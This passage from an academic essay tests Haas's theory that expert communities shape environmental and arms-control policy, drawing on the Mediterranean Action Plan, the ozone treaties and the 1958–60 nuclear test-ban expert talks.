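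This fits the prediction that binding instructions remove experts' influence on other governments, but it does not show that the instructions were the cause. Heavy industry discharged waste into the Rhône, which flows into the Mediterranean, so even a French negotiator free of instructions might have wanted narrow rules. A better test would compare France with a state that had similar industry but let its scientists speak freely. Italy was the nearest match, but it had neither France's central control over policy nor an environment ministry, so any difference would have several possible causes.

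French control had limits, since the 1980 protocol covers pollution from coastal outfalls, rivers and the air even though France had held back research on how pollutants travel. France also spent money on pollution control at home and kept records of industrial discharges, so its compliance did not depend on letting scientists negotiate freely. As a wealthy state with its own environment ministry, France could adopt controls for its own reasons, and the plan may have mattered less there than in Algeria.

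### Other explanations for the pattern

Haas calls the Mediterranean a most expected case, meaning one where the theory should hold if it holds anywhere. Governments were uncertain about a technical problem, UNEP wanted to build up the experts, and the early rules required little. If experts had failed to influence policy here, that would have been strong evidence against the theory, but their success is much weaker evidence that they would have influence in areas like defence, where governments share less information and care more about relative advantage.

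Another difficulty is that Haas describes the Algerian scientists as allies of the epistemic community, not members of it. They wanted research money and better equipment, and they agreed that pollution was serious, but they did not share the whole set of ecological beliefs. Algeria therefore supports the claim that trained scientists can change a government's policy, but it does not show that shared principled beliefs, which distinguish the theory from a general account of expert advice, caused the change. James Sebenius's picture of a core group that recruits partners with other motives fits Algeria at least as well.

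Governments may also have hired experts because they had already changed their minds. The dates in Algeria are compatible with persuasion, since UNEP's support came before Algeria joined the convention and passed its law. But the fish kills also came first, and they could have alarmed the government into looking for scientists. The leadership also changed when Boumediene, who had made the remark about bread, died in 1978, and Algeria joined the convention under his successor, Chadli Bendjedid. Interviews can help separate these explanations, but officials who joined an environmental agency have some reason to remember that their advice mattered. Minutes showing that ministers opposed controls until a particular scientific briefing would be stronger evidence.

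Skjaerseth (1996), in *The twentieth anniversary of the Mediterranean Action Plan*, doubted that governments joined mainly out of concern for the sea. Frantzi reports his argument that poorer countries gained training and monitoring equipment, while UNEP carried the financial burden until at least 1979. The meetings also let governments in conflict establish diplomatic ties. A government attracted by these benefits would have signed, attended meetings and accepted equipment regardless of what its ecologists believed.

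The plan has continued since the subsidy shrank, which is a partial test of this explanation. The member states now pay most of the costs through a trust fund, with contributions based on national wealth. That suggests they came to value the plan for more than the early UN money. But Skjaerseth considers the sums small for such a broad programme, so continued payment is weak evidence that governments had made the sea a priority.

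Tourism gave them another reason to act, because visitors avoid dirty beaches and tourist income in the region grew every year during the period. If tourism explains the pattern, countries that depended on foreign visitors should have acted first, and cleaned up beaches before dealing with less visible pollutants such as heavy metals. Tourism can also discourage a government from looking for pollution. Baruch Boxer, whom Kütting cites, thought governments had little interest in producing data that would oblige them to take expensive measures and could harm tourism and fishing.

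European Community law is a stronger rival explanation for the northern shore. France and Italy were members throughout, Greece joined in 1981 and Spain in 1986. Skjaerseth points out that other organisations, including the Community, required much of the same national legislation. Kütting adds that the negotiators took the list of substances in the 1980 protocol from Community law and from similar rules for the north-east Atlantic. If so, an important part of the protocol did not come from MED POL's own research. Haas could reply that experts often apply good ideas from one sea to another, and that scientists also advised on the Community rules. But the list would still not be evidence that this particular network shaped the policy. Community law cannot explain what happened in Algeria, Egypt or Israel, so the southern and eastern states are the better test of Haas's argument, even though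 the network's members are least reliably identified in Algeria.

Haas has a good answer to the claim that French power explains the plan. If it did, the plan should have served French interests and weakened as French dominance declined. Algeria became less dependent on France between the 1970s and the mid-1980s, as the French share of its imports fell from 32 to 23 per cent and the share of its exports going to France fell from 22 to 13.4 per cent. Over roughly the same years, Algeria became more supportive of the plan, and the states extended it to new sources of pollution. Haas also rejected the Marxist view that rich states imposed the plan on poor ones, because its terms were a compromise between the two. These tests rule out simple coercion, but they do less to rule out that poorer states cooperated in return for benefits.

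The evidence supports Haas's claims that UNEP's programme gave scientists resources and contacts, and that governments with scientists in regulatory posts went on to do more to control pollution. It is weaker for his claims that these scientists changed governments' basic aims, and that their shared beliefs explain their success better than their skills, their budgets and visible pollution such as dead fish.

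### Whether the sea became cleaner

Haas reports that about 33 per cent of Mediterranean beaches were unsafe for swimming when the plan began and about 20 per cent ten years later. Industry and tourism grew over the same period, so without controls one would have expected the beaches to get worse.

Beaches can become cleaner without the sea becoming cleaner, however. Tests of bathing water mainly detect bacteria from sewage, and a city can improve its results by building a longer outfall pipe that releases the same sewage farther from the shore. In addition, at the end of 1975 the European Community adopted a directive on bathing water that gave member states ten years to meet its standards, almost exactly the period that Haas's figures cover. Some of the improvement on French and Italian beaches might therefore have happened without the Barcelona Convention.

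Haas notes that the monitoring programme published water quality for regions of the sea, not for individual countries, to avoid embarrassing them. This probably made it easier for governments to share data. Haas can connect experts with policies and report an average improvement in the sea, but nobody can use the published figures to check whether the states with the strongest expert networks also had the cleanest water.

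Kütting objects more broadly that scholars of regimes have been asking the wrong question. She distinguishes institutional effectiveness, whether an agreement works well as an organisation and changes its members' behaviour, from environmental effectiveness, whether it prevents or removes the damage. Countries can join an agreement, meet regularly and submit reports while the water stays dirty. In her view, the Mediterranean plan succeeded politically without a matching improvement in the environment.

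Kütting bases this mainly on the rules. The first two protocols covered dumping and accidents but not the oil that tankers routinely release while loading and unloading, although oil was the main concern at the time. The protocol on land-based pollution listed substances to eliminate or restrict but set no emission limits or deadlines. It called for regular reviews, but these had not led to amendments by the time of her assessment. In 1985 the governments adopted ten targets for the following decade, including sewage treatment for every city of more than 100,000 people, but left them out of the binding treaties. Negotiations on offshore drilling, which heavily involved the oil industry, took nearly ten years.

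Kütting also doubts that the scientists had much effect. MED POL trained people, moved monitoring technology to poorer countries and produced technical reports, but she finds that these led to little action. Under the epistemic approach, a stronger scientific base should lead to stronger policy, and she thinks the Mediterranean case does not confirm this. She traces the problem partly to the negotiators. They are government officials who represent their countries' social and economic interests, work to administrative timetables and aim for what is feasible, while pollution may do irreversible damage.

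Kütting and Haas disagree partly because they used different evidence. Haas looked at what national governments did, and a government can go further than a treaty requires. Kütting looked at the treaties and at the links between the plan's research and its rules. A protocol without deadlines can coexist with strict laws in Israel and lax ones elsewhere. Kütting also infers the lack of environmental benefit largely from weak rules, though water measurements would be better evidence. But her criticism limits Haas's argument. If the experts wanted comprehensive controls and got a list without limits or dates, governments accepted their description of the problem more fully than their remedy.

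Skjaerseth later found that states reported poorly on what they had done and that reliable, continuous data on water quality were lacking. In 1997 the states adopted a programme with more specific limits and dates for land-based pollution, which answered part of Kütting's criticism. But more than twenty years after the land-based protocol came into force, Frantzi judged that its effect still could not be clearly estimated. Many cities had built sewage treatment plants, but some would probably have done so anyway. She accepts that experts helped to create the plan, doubts that they still drive it, and considers its legacy more diplomatic than scientific.

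Experts still advise the convention's members. *Make the Mediterranean a cooperation area for sustainable development*, by Plan Bleu, the action plan's research centre in France, describes MedECC, a network of more than 700 scientists from 35 countries that assesses climate and environmental change around the sea. According to Plan Bleu, 190 volunteer scientists from 25 countries contributed to MedECC's first report, in 2020. The parties to the Barcelona Convention formally endorsed the summaries of its reports in 2021, 2023 and 2025, so governments continue to accept common scientific findings in a region with serious political conflicts. Endorsing a summary commits a government to very little, however. To repeat Haas's test, a researcher would have to find out which of the 700 members hold regulatory posts and whether their countries have done more than the others.

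## The ozone treaties, explained by three kinds of study

Agreement on the ozone layer was harder to reach than agreement on the Mediterranean, where governments at first had to do little and anyone could see the tar on the beaches. Between 1987 and 1990 governments promised first to halve and then to end their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals found in refrigerators, aerosol cans, plastic foam and cleaning solvents. They did so to protect an invisible layer of gas in the stratosphere, while scientists were still arguing about how much of it was disappearing. Some scholars credit experts who held government posts, others credit officials who presented the disputed science skilfully, and others think each state weighed its own costs and benefits.

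### From a hypothesis to a phase-out

CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, which made them safe to handle and popular with industry. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that this stability also made them dangerous. CFCs survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom then takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂) and loses it to a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). The chlorine atom is left unchanged, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone matters because it absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. According to Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), James Lovelock, the British scientist whose instrument had detected CFCs in the air, had assumed that they were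 harmless.

The United States ended most use of CFCs in aerosols in 1978. World production dipped, then started rising again in the early 1980s and reached 2.28 billion pounds in 1985, with the United States making about 30 per cent of it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. Forecasts of ozone loss kept changing, and a government that preferred to wait could cite the revisions. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected CFCs eventually to destroy more than 16 per cent of the ozone layer. By March 1982 it expected a loss of 5 to 9 per cent, according to a timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology.

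In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research and monitoring but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. No model had predicted such a loss, and scientists disagreed about its cause.

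Talks on cuts resumed in December 1986, when the United States proposed a worldwide cut of 95 per cent by the next decade. In April 1987, under pressure from senior officials in Washington, the American negotiators retreated to a long-term cut of 50 per cent, and governments agreed on that figure at Montreal on 16 September 1987. On the same day, a NASA research aircraft flew from Chile into the Antarctic ozone hole. Its instruments found chlorine monoxide rising to about 500 times its normal level as ozone collapsed, according to C&EN (1988), the magazine of the American Chemical Society. The strongest evidence that chlorine caused the hole therefore came too late to influence the Montreal cut.

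The treaty's members soon went further. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists NASA had assembled to check earlier satellite readings, reported losses of 1.7 to 3 per cent over the northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986. DuPont, the largest producer, had just refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, told senators in a letter of 4 March that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions" (Greenpeace 1997). Three weeks later the company announced that it would stop production as substitutes became available (NJIT, *Additional Dates of Interest*). The twelve members of the European Community agreed on a ban in March 1989. In London in June 1990, 93 countries agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000.

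### Experts inside American agencies

Haas studied these events by process tracing. He conducted more than 35 interviews between 1988 and 1990 in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where UNEP has its headquarters, and read documents from UNEP and the US State Department. He concluded that an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers affected the timing and strictness of the controls. Its members gathered evidence and took it to governments and manufacturers, persuaded individual officials, and in some places captured the channels through which governments made decisions.

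Many of these people worked for the American government. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the members Haas identified, includes Robert Watson and Richard Stolarski at NASA. It also lists university scientists such as Rowland, Molina and Michael McElroy of Harvard, and two State Department officials, John Negroponte and Richard Benedick. It shows one member in West Germany, the meteorologist Paul Crutzen of the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry, and one in Britain, Farman. Watson was especially well placed because, while working for an agency of the most powerful participant, he organised the international assessments that the negotiators relied on.

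Including the diplomats in the epistemic community weakens the argument. Benedick led the American delegation and had no training in atmospheric science, so he hardly fits Haas's requirement of recognised competence in the field. If the man who presented the American position belongs to the community, the community influenced that position by definition. It is fairer to leave the officials out and check whether policy moved towards what the scientists had already recommended in public. It did. Rowland and Molina had called for an end to CFC releases in 1974, and the United States proposed something close to that twelve years later.

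The scientists' allies did not control the Office of Management and Budget or the Interior Department, where officials opposed strict limits. In May 1987 the *Washington Post* reported that the administration might recommend hats and sunglasses instead. The press attributed the idea to the Interior Secretary, Donald Hodel, but Haas was assured that somebody from another department had said it at a budget office briefing. The retreat from 95 to 50 per cent shows that opponents still had influence when the government set its final position. As Haas's general argument implies, the experts' influence depended on which offices their allies held.

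Haas thinks the community's most important effect was on the United States and DuPont, because once they had moved, every other government and firm faced a different choice. This part of his argument relies on American power as well as expertise. In 1987 senators introduced bills that would have restricted imports from countries without similar controls. Senator John Chafee asked Benedick at a hearing that May whether his bills had helped the negotiators get a strong treaty, and Benedick said they had. A European minister might have accepted the treaty because she believed the chemists, or because she feared losing American customers. Haas's evidence shows more clearly how experts influenced Washington than why other governments followed.

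### An agreement before the science was settled

A community can advise with authority only if its members agree, and in 1986 they still disagreed about a great deal. Haas notes that at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 processes driven by light occur in the stratosphere, but most computer models included only about 150 of these or fewer. The models' results also depended heavily on guesses about how fast CFC emissions would grow. Projected damage to public health was 90 per cent greater if emissions grew by 2.5 per cent a year than if they grew by 1.2 per cent.

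Litfin's *Ozone discourses* (1994) starts from this uncertainty. She emphasizes the role of "knowledge brokers", who translate research for policymakers and decide which findings to stress and how to describe them. In her account, a small group without much money or conventional political power persuaded governments to look past their usual short-term concerns and consider later generations. This framing is persuasive because CFCs can stay in the air for decades. A minister who waits for proof accepts damage that she can't quickly undo, so even an uncertain forecast can become a reason to act.

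In their hats-and-sunglasses proposal, the opponents presented the risk as a matter for individuals, who could protect their own skin, and the cost of new refrigerators as the main public concern. No measurement of the stratosphere can show which view is right. Litfin analyses the language of the debate because she thinks a convincing description of the problem gives people power when evidence is incomplete. *Science backs the politically correct*, India Environment Portal's review of her book, says that the epistemic community approach gives only a partial picture and that competing claims to knowledge were critical to the negotiations.

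Litfin's account explains the ozone hole's role better than one based on scientific consensus. The negotiators left the hole out of their calculations because nobody could yet explain it, but Litfin argues that it made a cautious reading of the science more believable. It is hard to find evidence for an influence that the negotiators set aside. Benedick called a newspaper article about the treaty "Acting Before the Disaster", which supports her reading, but he wrote it in January 1988, when he had a successful agreement to defend. Speeches and internal papers from before and after May 1985 would be better evidence. If officials used the language of precaution just as often before the discovery, the hole can't have made much difference to them.

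Haas and Litfin both credit a small number of people who understood the science, and several of Litfin's brokers worked in the agencies where Haas found his community. They disagree about the source of these people's influence. Haas attributes it to agreed knowledge and official posts, so it should weaken when the experts are divided. Litfin expects a skilful broker to have influence even then. This makes her theory more flexible but harder to refute, since researchers usually recognise a successful description only after it has succeeded.

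### What each country stood to lose

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994), in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, leave out persuasion and predict each country's position from two measurements. The first is its ecological vulnerability, or how much the pollution harms it, which they measured by skin cancer rates in the ozone case. The second is the cost of cutting pollution, as a share of national income. They expect a country with high harm and low costs to be a "pusher" for strict rules, and one with low harm and high costs to be a "dragger". If both are high, they expect it to be an "intermediate", and if both are low, a "bystander".

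Sprinz and Vaahtoranta judged that these predictions largely held for the ozone negotiations, but explained only the pushers well for acid rain in Europe. *National Self-interest* (2002) reports that Ian Rowlands later applied their scheme to climate change and found that 11 of 24 countries behaved as predicted. It presents the scheme as a first estimate of where countries will stand, to which researchers can add detail.

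Skin cancer rates are an imperfect measure of a country's vulnerability to ozone loss, because other things also cause skin cancer and there were too few countries to separate their effects statistically. More importantly, a high rate gives a government no reason to restrict CFCs until it learns that CFCs thin the ozone layer. Australians and Norwegians got skin cancer before 1974, but no government then had a policy on the ozone layer. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accept that leaders respond to a risk as science informs them of it, not to vulnerability alone. Their theory can therefore predict how governments will divide once scientists have identified the harm, but it takes the scientists' work as given.

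Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, ask whether the treaty changed anything. The ozone layer is a pure public good, since everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped to protect it. In the standard model, a country with income *y* chooses its cut in emissions *q*, at a price *p* per unit, to get the best combination of its remaining income, *y − pq*, and the total cut made by all countries. Each country takes the others' cuts as given, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which no country can do better by changing its policy alone. If countries have the same tastes, each one that contributes keeps the same amount of income, *y\**, and spends the rest on cuts, so *q = (y − y\*)/p*, which is a straight line on a graph of cuts against income.

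Murdoch and Sandler found that, after allowing for differences in taste, the cuts in CFC emissions that countries made in the late 1980s rose almost linearly with national income. An earlier version, Sandler and Murdoch's *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, attributes most of the variation in cuts to national income and two measures of taste. If this is right, the Montreal Protocol mainly recorded what governments would have done separately, and experts did not need to persuade them to cooperate.

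The emissions data are in dispute. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that most of the figures were estimates that filled gaps in the records, and that they overstated the cuts compared with what countries had reported to UNEP. He suspects that the estimation method helped produce the link with national income. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that policymakers at the time had only those figures to respond to. That would justify using the data to describe what governments believed, but not to measure how much they cut.

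Other economists reached different conclusions with different methods. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and rejected the view that the treaty merely recorded what states would have done anyway. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, studied which countries ratified the treaty and rejected free riding (benefiting from others' cuts without making any) as a motive. The straight line also covers only the early cuts. In London, governments set up a fund to pay for poorer countries to replace CFCs, which a model of countries acting alone does not explain.

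Even if the line is real, experts may still have mattered, because the model takes a country's preference for ozone protection as given, and Haas claims that scientists created that preference. Two countries with the same income but different scientific advisers could make different cuts, and a researcher using the model would attribute the difference to preferences and miss any influence the advisers had.

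### The United States and West Germany

The theories make different predictions about particular countries. The United States and West Germany both had large chemical industries and would find it expensive to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta classify West Germany as a dragger but the United States as an intermediate, because it had more to fear from skin cancer.

| | United States in 1986 | West Germany in 1986 | What would move West Germany |
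|---|---|---|---|
| Haas | Leads, because community members hold federal posts | Lags, because its best-known member has no regulatory post | American pressure, or experts taking office |
| Litfin | Leads if officials who stress precaution win the argument | Depends on whose description of the risk prevails | An event that makes caution more convincing |
| Sprinz and Vaahtoranta | Takes a middle position | Resists strict cuts | Cheaper substitutes, or evidence of greater harm |

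In December 1986 the United States proposed a 95 per cent cut, which went much further than a middle position. This supports Haas, since American scientists had the best access to government and the American delegation made the most ambitious proposal of any large producer. The interest-based theory correctly predicts that the United States would go further than West Germany, but it underestimates how far. It better explains why the American delegation went down to 50 per cent four months later, since a country with high costs should hesitate once the departments that represent industry get involved.

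West Germany is harder for all three kinds of study to explain. By May 1987 *Nature* was reporting that the country intended to eliminate CFCs by 2000, so it had stopped being a dragger before Montreal and well before DuPont's reversal. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta treat both countries as awkward cases, because each came to support large reductions despite its classification. They argue more generally that countries accept stricter rules as substitutes become cheaper, and that some also want to sell the substitutes. This fits German policy in 1990, when the government promised to phase out CFCs by 1995 after concluding that alternatives were close to commercial use for almost every purpose. It fits the spring of 1987 less well, because few alternatives were ready then.

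Haas could cite Crutzen, but the German parliament's commission on protecting the atmosphere, on which Crutzen sat, began its work only in late 1987, after the government had changed its position. American diplomatic pressure came earlier and could have caused the change, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Britain faced the same pressure and kept resisting. Haas's interviews don't settle the matter, because he conducted them in Britain and France but not in West Germany.

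Litfin's approach suggests looking at how Germans understood environmental risk. In the early 1980s they discovered extensive damage to their forests, and their government changed its policy on acid rain as a result. Voters and ministers who had already seen an invisible pollutant kill trees may have found the warning about ozone easier to believe. But this is an explanation after the fact, and it would be more convincing if German officials had drawn the comparison themselves in papers from 1986 and early 1987.

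Domestic politics probably matters too. The Greens had held seats in the West German parliament since 1983, while no comparable party sat in Britain's. This fits Putnam's argument that governments bargain at home and abroad at the same time, which none of the three approaches uses much. The comparison supports Haas's explanation of why the United States moved first and a cost-based explanation of the final German phase-out. Several explanations remain possible for the German change of 1987.

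### Engineers from industry

The dispute over who first persuaded whom does little to explain why the controls became stricter after 1987. *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Parson's history based on interviews and archives, gives a large role to expert assessments. National scientific panels had issued separate and sometimes conflicting reports in the 1970s and early 1980s, so each side could quote the report it liked. In Parson's account, the international assessment led by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization in 1985 narrowed the range of claims negotiators could credibly make. Governments could still disagree about policy, but it was harder for them to dispute the chemistry.

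After Montreal the members also needed to know whether industry could manage without CFCs. They set up technical panels, and many of the engineers on them worked for companies that made or used the chemicals. Parson argues that this helped, because the engineers knew which processes could change and how fast, and their firms learned about solutions that competitors and suppliers had found. In their first report, in 1989, the panels concluded that countries could cut the five controlled CFCs by at least 95 per cent by 2000. The members agreed to a phase-out the following year. Each time the members tightened the controls, firms had another reason to look for substitutes, and the substitutes they found made it easier to tighten the controls again.

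Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015) call this approach "start and strengthen" in *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*. They stress that the treaty's members receive the panels' advice unedited, so no government can soften it before the others read it. They are insiders, and Stephen Andersen, an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, was a chair of the technology panel, so they have reason to value the panels' work.

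The panels don't fit Haas's definition well. Governments had already decided that CFC use should fall, so a manufacturer's refrigeration engineer could help without sharing the atmospheric scientists' values or wanting a ban. In Dunlop's terms, the experts served an end that governments had set, although their finding that a phase-out was feasible also changed the end that governments set next.

Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that firms shaped the schedule because they controlled the technology for substitutes. He criticises scholars who see regulation only as forcing firms to innovate. A firm that expects to sell a substitute has an interest in telling a panel that the old product can be phased out, but also in recommending its own substitute. Parson's engineers could correct one another when their employers' interests differed, so a panel drawn from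 many companies was less open to this bias than one drawn from a few producers.

*Ozone and climate governance* (2018) goes further, disputing the assumptions that science drives policy and that a single international assessment is essential. The American aerosol ban of 1978 is a strong example in its favor, since it came well before any unified assessment. Parson's argument holds better for agreement among many states than for one state's first steps.

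### Scientists on a company's payroll

The ozone case also bears on whether experts can resist an employer, since the company scientists Haas cites for keeping to their findings worked on the ozone layer.

The clearest example is at DuPont. Mack McFarland, its principal scientific adviser on CFCs, was a member of the Ozone Trends Panel. According to LitCharts' study guide to *Merchants of Doubt*, a DuPont scientist on the panel persuaded the company's executives to stop making CFCs. The timing fits this account, since the chairman refused before the panel's report came out and the company reversed its position soon after. DuPont called the panel's findings "important new information", and nothing else of note changed in the three weeks between the refusal and the reversal.

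Other pressures had been building for longer. DuPont had promised in the 1970s to stop production if CFCs proved harmful, and three senators had just reminded it in public. The Los Angeles Times, in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, reported that company officials denied that the letter had influenced them, but that they skipped the senator who had instigated it when they visited senators to explain the decision. The executives could afford to agree with the scientist advising them, because CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, a small part of DuPont's sales, and the company expected to profit from the change. Dialogue Earth quotes the head of DuPont's CFC division in 1988 on "an opportunity for a billion-pound market".

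Not every company expert behaved in this way. Linden, a journalist, reports that a DuPont scientist was still arguing in print in 1982 that CFCs were short-lived. *Dynamics of Doubt*, a history of the American society of heating and refrigeration engineers, describes more than a decade of resistance to CFC controls, due partly to the engineers' professional identity. The engineers had technical training, professional standards and regular contact with one another, but their field had grown up around the chemicals, so their expertise did not ensure independence. McFarland, by contrast, belonged to atmospheric science, whose findings did not depend on refrigeration.

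Several conditions helped the DuPont scientist, and they may be missing elsewhere. Other scientists had the same ozone readings, so colleagues outside the company could have noticed if he distorted the findings. His employer allowed him to serve on a public panel with those colleagues. The company could also replace the product, and its leaders had promised to follow the science. A government can meet these conditions too, as when NASA let its scientists publish findings that other departments disliked and Congress held hearings at which university scientists also spoke. France did not meet them in the Mediterranean talks.

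A secretive employer removes most of this protection. If it owns the only data, nobody outside can check whether its experts are reporting it fairly. An employer that cannot easily abandon the activity also has more reason to push for a convenient answer. The DuPont case supports Haas's view that a salary does not determine what a scientist believes, but it gives little reason to expect the same result where the employer controls what the scientist can see and say.

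University scientists also faced pressure. *Ozone Warning*, in the Los Angeles Times, described the professional harm that Rowland, who worked for the University of California, suffered because of his warning. A DuPont spokesman conceded that Rowland "may have suffered unduly". But his independent employer let him keep speaking during the fourteen years industry took to accept his conclusion.

### The state of the ozone layer

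The treaty's scientific panel still reports every few years on whether the controls are working. In its 2022 assessment, which the World Meteorological Organization and UNEP released in January 2023, the panel found that the ozone layer was recovering. If countries keep their current policies, it expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Recovery takes this long because CFCs from past decades are still in the air.

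Government scientists have also detected a serious breach of the treaties. In 2018 researchers led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions of CFC-11, which countries had agreed to stop producing by 2010, had been rising since about 2012. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the findings became public and the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers.

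## Histories of government scientists in nuclear arms control

The DuPont scientist who alerted his company's executives to the ozone losses had the protection of colleagues elsewhere with the same readings, which scientists in nuclear weapons laboratories seldom have. Their governments classify most of what they know, decide which conferences they may attend, and can prosecute them for telling a foreign colleague too much. If experts from hostile states could still act as one community, Haas's theory would hold in much harsher conditions than those of his Mediterranean case.

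### An American idea that reached Moscow

Adler starts from the fact that no leader had experienced a war between two nuclear powers. Leaders' expectations of such a war, and their beliefs about whether they could control it, depended on civilian strategists' theories and models. In the late 1950s these strategists were mostly economists, physicists and political scientists at American universities and at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force.

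Many of the strategists shared the causal belief that missile defences could make war more likely by weakening an enemy's ability to strike back. Suppose two enemies have 1,000 missiles each, and a surprise attack would destroy 800 of the victim's. The victim could still fire 200 in return, which should deter the attack. If the attacker builds a defence that can shoot down 190 of those, only ten would get through. The attacker might then risk a war, and the other side would have to build more missiles or be ready to fire first in a crisis. These strategists concluded that enemies could gain by agreeing not to build missile defences.

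Some advocates of arms control took office under President Kennedy, including Jerome Wiesner, an engineer from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who became his science adviser in 1961. Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency the same year. The argument against missile defences reached the Soviet Union through books, unofficial conferences and official talks. In June 1967 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, put it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who was not persuaded and said that missile defences saved lives. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to 200 interceptors at two sites.

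Adler calls the community national because Americans developed the theory in the United States and their government chose it as the basis for negotiating with the Soviets. The Mediterranean scientists, by contrast, worked in several countries and advised their own governments.

The Soviet government also had a simpler reason to sign the ABM Treaty. By 1972 it had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and it had little interest in competing in defensive technology, where the Americans were ahead. To show that the argument about retaliation persuaded Soviet officials, a historian would need Soviet papers in which they used it among themselves before they had anything to gain by repeating it to Americans.

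### The Conference of Experts, 1958

The Soviet Union announced at the end of March 1958 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive, this put Washington under great political pressure. President Eisenhower answered that scientists should first work out how to police a ban. Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev at first dismissed such talks as a delaying tactic but agreed to them in May.

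The American government chose its scientists with domestic politics in mind. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes a team that included an opponent of a ban (Ernest Lawrence), a moderate supporter (Robert Bacher) and a "neutral" chairman (James Fisk). The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons, opposed a ban, while Eisenhower tended to favour one. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told reporters that he did not expect the scientists to need political guidance. The Eastern side had four delegations, but Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, written for the CIA, describes the conference as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West.

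The experts held 30 sessions in Geneva over seven weeks in July and August. Underground explosions were the hardest problem because the experts had seismic measurements of only one, an American test called Rainier with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT). They still agreed that a workable system was technically feasible, and the one they described allowed a lot of access, considering how secretive their governments were. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*, they recommended 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten on ships. Inspection teams might collect samples at suspicious sites, and Scoville adds that a country taking air samples over its own territory would carry foreign observers on the flights.

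The agreement soon broke down. In October 1958 the United States completed a series of 37 tests, including seven underground, five of which gave useful seismic signals. Fisk told American officials that these data were considerably more reliable than those from the Rainier test, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. American seismologists now thought small underground tests were much harder to detect and identify. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data, and *Time* reported that they had embraced the original plan "as if they had thought of it themselves". The Soviet Union sent its seismologists back to Geneva in November 1959.

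In these second talks the experts disagreed along national lines. The Soviets argued that the American seismograph, the Benioff, distorted signals and did not match the instrument specified in 1958. The Americans replied that no existing instrument matched it, including the Soviet one. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko wanted to exclude readings from two Californian stations and from every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion. The American mathematician John Tukey accused him of distorting the numbers.

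The dispute with the largest consequences was over the formula for estimating an explosion's yield in kilotons, *Y*, from the magnitude of its seismic waves, *M*. The Americans fitted their data with *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*. The Soviets left out the smaller explosions, recalculated some magnitudes and preferred *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*. The formulas agree for an explosion of about 45 kilotons, but for a one-kiloton test the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula gives 4.2. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so the choice of formula affects how many earthquakes a monitoring system must distinguish from a bomb. In 1958 the experts had estimated 10,000 a year for a one-kiloton threshold. The Americans now estimated 25,000, and the Soviets estimated 3,000 in their final report.

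Barth concludes that the uncertainty in the science left room for both readings, and that the experts' disagreement reflected the diplomats'. This supports the prediction that instructions stop experts from influencing other governments. The instructions for the Soviet chairman, Yevgeny Fedorov, ruled out any change to the 1958 findings on detection, so the Americans could hardly have produced evidence that would change his position. The Soviet experts also had to rely on American measurements, because only the United States had exploded bombs underground.

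The American scientists did not simply follow their policy preferences, however. Albert Latter of RAND, a declared opponent of a test ban, argued that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Hans Bethe, an outspoken supporter of arms control, defended the theory even though it hurt the prospects of the treaty he wanted. The Soviet experts replied that a cavity would make no difference or might even strengthen the signal.

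Later tests showed that each side had made errors that favored its own negotiating position. In 1966 an American explosion in a cavity produced a signal about 70 times weaker than it would have without the cavity, so the muffling was real but smaller than the Americans had calculated. More than 1,500 underground tests over three decades also showed that seismologists could monitor a ban much better than the Americans had feared. The network proposed in 1958 would have done more than the negotiators then thought necessary.

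The experts' disagreement alone did not end the negotiations. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning only underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, and the Soviet Union accepted on the condition that both sides also temporarily stopped smaller tests. On 1 May, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit where leaders might have settled the remaining issues collapsed. The 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except underground.

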